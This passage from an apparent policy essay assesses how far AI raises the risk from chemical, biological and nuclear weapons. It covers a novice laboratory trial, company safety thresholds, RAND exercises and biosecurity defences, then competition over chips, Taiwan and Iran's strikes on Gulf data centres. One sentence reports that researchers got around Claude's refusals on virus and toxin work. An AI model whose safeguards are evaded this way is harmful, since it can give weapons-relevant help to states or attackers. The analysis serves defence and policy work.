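AI could still weaken this limit indirectly. If it cut manufacturing costs as sharply as Pimpale expects, nuclear plants would become cheaper too. A government might also use AI to disguise its purchases, though inspectors could use it to look for suspicious trade and construction. A terrorist group would still have to steal or buy fissile material, so guarding existing stocks protects against nuclear terrorism however good AI models become.

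Chemical weapons do not multiply after release, so an attacker needs a large quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, restricts important ingredients and requires member states to report on them. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained chemists and its own production plant, killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A chatbot would teach an untrained person more than it would have taught the cult, but that person would lack the cult's money and production plant. Researchers have published much less about how AI could help people make chemical weapons than biological ones, so any judgement about the chemical risk is less certain.

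### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Biological weapons are the hardest case because their materials are less scarce and a contagious disease can spread by itself. The main question is whether AI can replace practical experience. The largest public test of this is a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran between June and August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

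The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that modelled producing a virus, using a harmless one. They could all search the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

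Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6 times. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

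The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

A small advantage on each task could compound over a long project. But for the whole three-task sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimated gain of only about a factor of 1.3, compared with the 2.7 that results from multiplying three gains of 1.4. One possible reason is that people who manage one task tend to manage the next, with or without help.

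Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they learned some skills better by watching. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test whether a novice could complete a real project alone.

Some of the failures came from bad advice rather than poor lab technique. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen suitable materials for one task and that only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, had succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate in the hands-on part was 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

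Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for that task. If all of them had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. But it still weakens the claim that only a lack of practical skill held the novices back.

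### What newer models change

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and by early November 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that new trials could show more uplift.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) refers to controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to an advanced AI model. A better plan removes one obstacle, but the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that much can still go wrong afterwards.

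Current models also struggle to decide what to do next in research. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. An expert could supply such hints, but a novice might not know they were needed.

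OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Like LabBench, the test has agents work without a person, so it does not measure how much they would improve a person's work.

### Why experts and states may gain more than novices

AI can speed up a state laboratory's work even if the same model could not guide a novice through an experiment, because the laboratory already has the staff, equipment and materials that a novice lacks. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London made this point, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which cited The Guardian. She said AI could help researchers identify genetic changes that make a disease more dangerous, amplifying expertise instead of replacing it.

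AI developers draw a similar distinction when they set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic made a stronger claim about skilled users in its June 2026 system card, a safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

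Companies make these judgements about their own products, and outsiders cannot check all the evidence. Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a model it was selling, although it may benefit from a reputation for caution. The judgement about Mythos 5 concerns what the model could do without safeguards, not what the public can get from it.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Digi24 reports that some of them got around the restrictions after Claude refused. It adds that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a company may be unable to tell a weapons programme from public health research from the requests alone.

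Participants in the Livermore workshop thought that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly had the ability to make biological weapons, and that Russia and North Korea probably had significant stockpiles. Some doubted how serious the threat was, because little public evidence supports the official assessments. For such states, AI would matter more for making a weapon easier to control or harder to trace than for making it possible. A weapon that is harder to trace would do more damage to deterrence, because states are the attackers that retaliation can reach.

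Nuclear-armed states can also use AI in their weapons programmes. They already have fissile material, so faster simulation and design could help them maintain or improve their warheads. This could contribute to an arms race, but it would not create new nuclear powers. A government seeking its first weapon would gain less from the same software until it had fissile material.

### Why the danger may be smaller

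The Livermore participants expected bioterrorism to remain a fairly low threat. Most terrorist groups want dramatic attacks that the public will connect with their cause, and an outbreak is slow and hard to attribute. Apocalyptic groups may want mass death for its own sake, but participants considered them too few and too small to develop biological weapons. They thought AI would not replace the many skills needed to produce, store, transport and deliver them.

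Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. In 2025, Indian police investigated a suspected plot whose members had allegedly used chatbots to look for information about a toxin, but Digi24 says it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

Other specialists think this argument relies too much on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing a task. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make a bomb. They argue that language models can put into words much of what such a project needs. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only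 basic laboratory skills.

The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can learn a great deal alone. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and a bomb is a different problem from a disease. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The low completion rates in the trial give reason to doubt that novices would find even basic work easy, though participants had only eight weeks and were not selected for determination.

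The two main reassurances also conflict. Buchanan and colleagues write that the technical barriers to biological weapons seem low and that nobody can explain well why attackers have hardly ever used these weapons. They suggest that a taboo may be stronger than people assume. AI may change little if the barriers are already low, because safety then depends on very few people wanting to attack, but if the barriers are high, AI could remove something that has protected everyone.

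Few people would want to make a weapon of mass destruction, but their rarity offers less protection as more people become able to make one. If 10,000 people could make a weapon and one in a million of them wanted to, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million, the expected number would be one. People with the necessary skill may be less inclined to attack than others, so the example shows only why a small average increase in ability could matter if it reached enough people.

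### RAND's viral uplift exercises

Governments may have to respond before anyone settles how much AI helps attackers. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved, describes the exercises as two-hour tabletop discussions of what participants would do.

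The participants did not settle on one policy. Their advice depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them completely. They also differed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers, what should trigger escalation, and how much science and commerce to give up for security.

They found it easier to say what the government lacked. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of the spread of these weapons, more intelligence and counterintelligence, and advance planning. Retaliation could not have prevented the accident in the scenario, which helps explain why they put early warning first.

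A February 2025 exercise in Munich, described by O'Prey and Teran in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, imagined a deliberate attack in which extremists use AI to help engineer a disease that kills 60 million people. NTI (2025), the security organisation that co-hosted the exercise, concluded that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, lacked the abilities and speed to manage the problem. Both exercises assumed that AI had already helped someone produce a catastrophic disease, so they offer evidence about how prepared governments are but not about how likely such an event is.

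### Matching the defence to the attacker

A RAND report from August 2026 sorts possible attackers into six types, from poorly equipped individuals to states with research nearly as advanced as America's. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains the report's central trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Governments can block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but may be unable to deter one driven by ideology. They can deter a state programme, but usually cannot block it. The report therefore proposes nine overlapping defences against events at least ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic.

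To deter states, governments need to get better at identifying who is behind a biological attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense later warned, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire, that AI could help design biological agents that existing methods cannot trace, though it also expects AI to improve those methods. Laboratory evidence may show that someone altered a disease but not who ordered it, so governments would still need intelligence from human sources and communications. They would also have to persuade allies, because a secret finding that nobody else believes may not justify retaliation.

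Denial works even when the attacker remains unknown. If the number of infections doubles every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner means acting when there are one-eighth as many cases. The Livermore participants complained that officials often do not know what to do with surveillance data or who should act on it. If officials spent those 15 days deciding, they would lose the advantage of early detection.

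AI can also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. Buchanan and colleagues stress that the attacker still has an advantage, because a disease spreads by itself while health workers must deliver treatments one person at a time. Factories, stockpiles and public trust may therefore matter as much as faster research. The workshop summary describes the United States as reducing its preparedness, with biosecurity bodies standing down and the country withdrawing from the World Health Organization.

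Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous material. Most compare each order with a list of known threats, but *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. CSIS considered that ability well beyond the AI of the time. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* has since reported that researchers used AI to compose complete genomes for 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. This is still far from designing a human disease, but it supports checking what ordered DNA would do as well as whether it appears on a list.

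RAND's analysts also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warnings. Suppose three organisations each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent customers and correctly flag 80 per cent of dangerous ones. Among a million innocent customers, each would flag about 10,000. If their errors were independent, all three would flag about one of the million, and all three would flag a dangerous customer about half the time. Legitimate disease researchers might trigger all three warnings, however, so investigators would still need to check who each flagged customer was.

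Limits on access to models can stop some novices early. Developers monitor use, have people review suspicious requests and restrict certain abilities to approved users. These controls do much less against a state that can build its own model or steal one. Many specialised tools for biological design are also open source, so anyone can copy them and no company can later withdraw access.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to develop medicines and try to prevent AI's misuse. According to Hindustan Times, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND's analysts warn that several of their proposed defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Governments therefore cannot wait for a conclusive laboratory trial before they begin.

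## Could competition for chips, energy and minerals lead to war?

AI depends on chips, memory, minerals, electricity and data centers. A few countries or companies control some of these, and governments already withhold them from rivals. A state that expected to lose access might go to war, which could bring nuclear powers into conflict even if AI never threatened anyone's nuclear arsenal.

### When shortage leads to war

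Liberal theorists expect trade to discourage war, because fighting a trading partner is expensive. Realists often expect the opposite, because dependence makes states feel vulnerable. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that the outcome depends on leaders' expectations. They keep the peace if they think trade will continue, but war becomes more attractive if they think they will lose it. A state that tries to become less dependent can also alarm the other side, leading to what he calls a trade-security spiral.

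A simple calculation shows the logic. Let V be the value of continued trade, L the loss from being cut off, W the expected result of a war and q the chance that trade continues. War looks better than peace when:

q < (W + L) / (V + L)

If continued trade is worth 100 to a state (V), a cut-off would mean a loss of 60 (L), and war has a net value of −20 (W), the state would fight if it thought the chance of continued trade was below 25 per cent. If substitutes reduced the loss from a cut-off to 10, it would never gain by fighting, because war would hurt it more than the shortage. Peace therefore depends on how quickly a state could replace what it buys, as well as how much it buys.

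Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of cases. Reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years before them, and so left out rivals who stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Copeland's figure therefore cannot show how often the fear of a cut-off leads to war. Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, asks how far ahead leaders look, which matters for AI because the worst consequences of falling behind may be years away.

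Oil can help test whether competition for resources leads to war, since armies and economies have depended on it for a century. In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding argues that the burdens of invasion and occupation, international retaliation and damaged relations with oil companies deter states from starting major wars over oil. In Karam, Ashford and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-4* (2021), she reports classifying all 180 conflicts in oil-rich territory between 1912 and 2010 and finding that, with one possible exception, oil was never the main reason a state started a war.

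The possible exception is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's oil to relieve an economic crisis, but Meierding concludes from the regime's archives that he invaded mainly because he believed the United States was trying to overthrow him, partly by manipulating oil prices.

Her critics accept that wars for oil are rare but think she goes too far. Emma Ashford says more than 85 per cent of the 180 conflicts had little to do with oil, which leaves fewer than 27 that test the claim. Jeff Colgan points out that oil can help cause a war without being the only cause.

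The most useful disagreement is about Japan, which attacked the United States and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies in 1941, months after Washington had cut off its oil. Meierding calls the invasion of the Indies a campaign for oil within a war that had begun for other reasons. Fordham adds that many Japanese officials expected to lose, and that assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge. The embargo probably affected when and where Japan attacked, but other leaders might have backed down.

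Chips would be harder to seize than oil. An occupier can pump oil with its own engineers, but a captured chip plant would soon need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, and its staff might flee or refuse to work. The obstacles Meierding describes therefore apply even more strongly to chips. Copeland's argument is harder to dismiss, because a state that fears being left behind might fight to deny chips to its rival without hoping to use them itself.

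### Who controls what AI needs

The estimates in the table are rough. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment.

| Input | Who controls it | How fast others could replace it | Use as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chips | Taiwan makes around nine-tenths, using Dutch machines | Several years for a new plant | American controls on China since 2022 |
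| High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean companies and one American | Several years | American controls on China since 2024 |
| Rare earths | China refines around nine-tenths | Several years for a refinery, often longer for a mine | Chinese export licences since 2025 |
| Electricity | Mostly each country itself | A year or two for solar power, longer for nuclear plants and grid lines | Little between the United States and China |
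| Data-centre sites | Host governments and cloud companies | About two years for a large building | Iranian strikes and threats in 2026 |

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed its policy several times since. In 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and then let sales resume. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Even when sales are legal, Chinese leaders cannot count on them continuing. They have responded by funding a domestic chip industry, as Copeland's spiral would predict, but doing so costs much less than going to war.

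China has its own leverage. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers ran short within weeks. Washington then eased some restrictions, including those on chip-design software. In October Beijing announced much wider controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to military users in Japan, whose prime minister had suggested that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

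The 2025 dispute is the best recent evidence that economic pressure can end in a bargain. Each government held something the other could not quickly replace, so both had a reason to settle. That balance may not last. If one side builds its own supply first, it will have less to lose from the next dispute, and the other may feel pressure to act before that supply is ready.

Electricity is a weaker reason for war, since building power stations at home costs a country far less than conquering another country's. Imported fuel and equipment are easier to disrupt. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some data-centre projects in the Gulf.

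### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

The optimistic argument is that Taiwan's chip plants protect it. A war would probably stop production, through bombing, blockade or the loss of foreign supplies, and China, the United States and most of the world would suffer. An invader could not expect to capture a working industry. China also claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips, so the plants are unlikely to be its main reason for any attack.

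The argument weakens if only one side can buy the best chips. If the chips were worth 100 units a year to the United States but only 20 to China because of export controls, the United States would lose five times as much as China if the plants were destroyed. A Chinese government that thought AI would decide the balance of power might count this as a relative gain. Export controls that slow China's AI research could therefore also make Taiwan's plants a weaker deterrent.

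China would still lose many of the less advanced chips it buys from Taiwan, along with much of its foreign trade, and it would risk war with a nuclear power. It might also gain little time, because the Taiwanese company TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But as production shifts to the United States, the country has less economic reason to defend Taiwan, so the shift could make an attack look less useful but also less dangerous to Chinese leaders.

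Trade in general may restrain the United States and China less than people hope. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade*, which uses British policy in the First World War as its main case, finds that enemies often keep trading while they fight. It concludes that economic ties could not be used to stop a conflict between the two countries from escalating. If leaders expect some trade to continue during a war, the threat of losing it deters them less. This does not apply to chip plants that have been destroyed, since they cannot sell to either side.

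The argument that AI makes war over Taiwan more likely depends on two beliefs, that a lead in AI would be decisive and that China cannot catch up without Taiwan's chips. No one has shown that Chinese leaders hold both. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would keep the loser of the AI race secure is a reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. As Chinese chipmaking improves, it also becomes less plausible that China needs Taiwan's chips to catch up.

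### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

Data centres have already become targets in a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards.

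*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, as targets of Iran's attack. It calls the attack the first documented case of a military deliberately striking commercial data centres. The two direct hits in the UAE are well established. In Bahrain, AWS said that a drone struck close to its building, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran narrowly missed or was aiming at something else. Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, reported that the United States responded by attacking an Iranian data centre.

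In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard made a larger but doubtful claim that its cruise missiles had completely destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain, in retaliation for an alleged American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) noted that Bahrain had not confirmed it. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS had already lost its whole Bahrain region after a second disruption in April. Any missiles that hit the centre would therefore have struck a site that was no longer serving customers.

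### Why Iran chose them

Iranian state television said the attacks on Gulf data centres were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf partners and using up their air defences. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making investment in the centres a test of loyalty and then giving them military uses.

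Neither UNIDIR nor Just Security found public evidence that these centres served any military. American rules require contractors to keep defence data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. Forces might still use a nearby centre to run AI programs, because data takes longer to reach a distant one.

Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a data centre only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must generally treat the building as civilian. If it serves both military and civilian customers, the United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military target, while the Red Cross says an attacker must also weigh the harm to its civilian parts. UNIDIR warns that armies may rely on computers in neutral countries, which could tempt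 their enemies to spread the war there.

### What the attacks achieved

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up trying to recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved their data elsewhere. Unlike the owner of an oil field, the owner of a data centre can copy its contents abroad in advance, though not its chips.

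Larger AI sites would be harder to replace. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. At that price, the 5-gigawatt complex planned in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion. OpenAI had agreed to be its first tenant but had not signed a lease by September. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that such complexes rely on exposed cooling units, generators and turbines, so an attacker could stop the work without destroying the chips.

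The UAE is rethinking the complex, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials have considered dispersing the buildings, putting some underground and stationing drone defences nearby. These changes would add cost, but dispersal would force an attacker to hit many more targets.

Iran has also tried to frighten companies away. The Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as "legitimate targets" on 31 March, Faye Simanjuntak wrote for the Asia Society. The list included American technology giants and the Emirati company G42, according to EnterpriseAM. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors that supplied money, land or energy to AI companies helping Iran's enemies.

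So far the threats have mostly failed. EnterpriseAM found in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf was generally continuing, despite much higher insurance costs. In May, Soliman (2026) had argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that reports of the end of those plans were wrong. But continued work on existing projects is only weak evidence that the threats have failed, since companies may still build their next projects elsewhere.

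Analysts disagree about how much the Gulf attacks change war. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech sees a new kind of target but no significant change in the nature of war. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that very large AI sites will become high-value targets and that new hubs will alter defence planning in the Indo-Pacific. The attacks support the prediction about targets. They cannot show what would happen if China or the United States bombed a data centre on the other's soil, because neither Iran nor the Gulf states had nuclear weapons.

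### Where the nuclear link is shown and where it is only asserted

Export controls coerce a government without damaging anything. Sabotage does damage, usually in secret, and could include attempts to stop a rival's AI project. Iran's drone strikes were open acts of war, though they were also meant to coerce. These three kinds of action differ greatly in how likely they are to lead to nuclear use, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

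The disputes over chips and minerals in 2025 ended in negotiation, and nobody has shown that they raised the risk of nuclear war. Copeland's history does not settle whether such disputes could raise it, because his evidence about rivals that depended heavily on each other comes mainly from before nuclear weapons existed. Eleven of his case periods come from the Cold War, but the superpowers traded little with each other then. UNIDIR gives good reasons to think that attacks on data centres could widen a war, but does not show how that would lead to nuclear use.

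The link between this competition and nuclear war is strongest over Taiwan, because a war there could set two nuclear powers against each other. In Keay's simulations, states tend to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a regional war, and a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear in the same way. That danger would be much the same whether the war began over chips or sovereignty. For now, analysts assert that a shortage of chips would make China attack but don't have evidence for it.

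A chip shortage could also add to a state's fear that a rival's AI will neutralise its nuclear deterrent, by making the state doubt that it could catch up.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think ordinary arms control suits AI badly, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into both. They want leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. If armies also kept that hardware in separate buildings, an enemy would have less excuse to bomb civilian data centres. But armies would have a reason to refuse, because the enemy would also know more precisely where to find the military ones.
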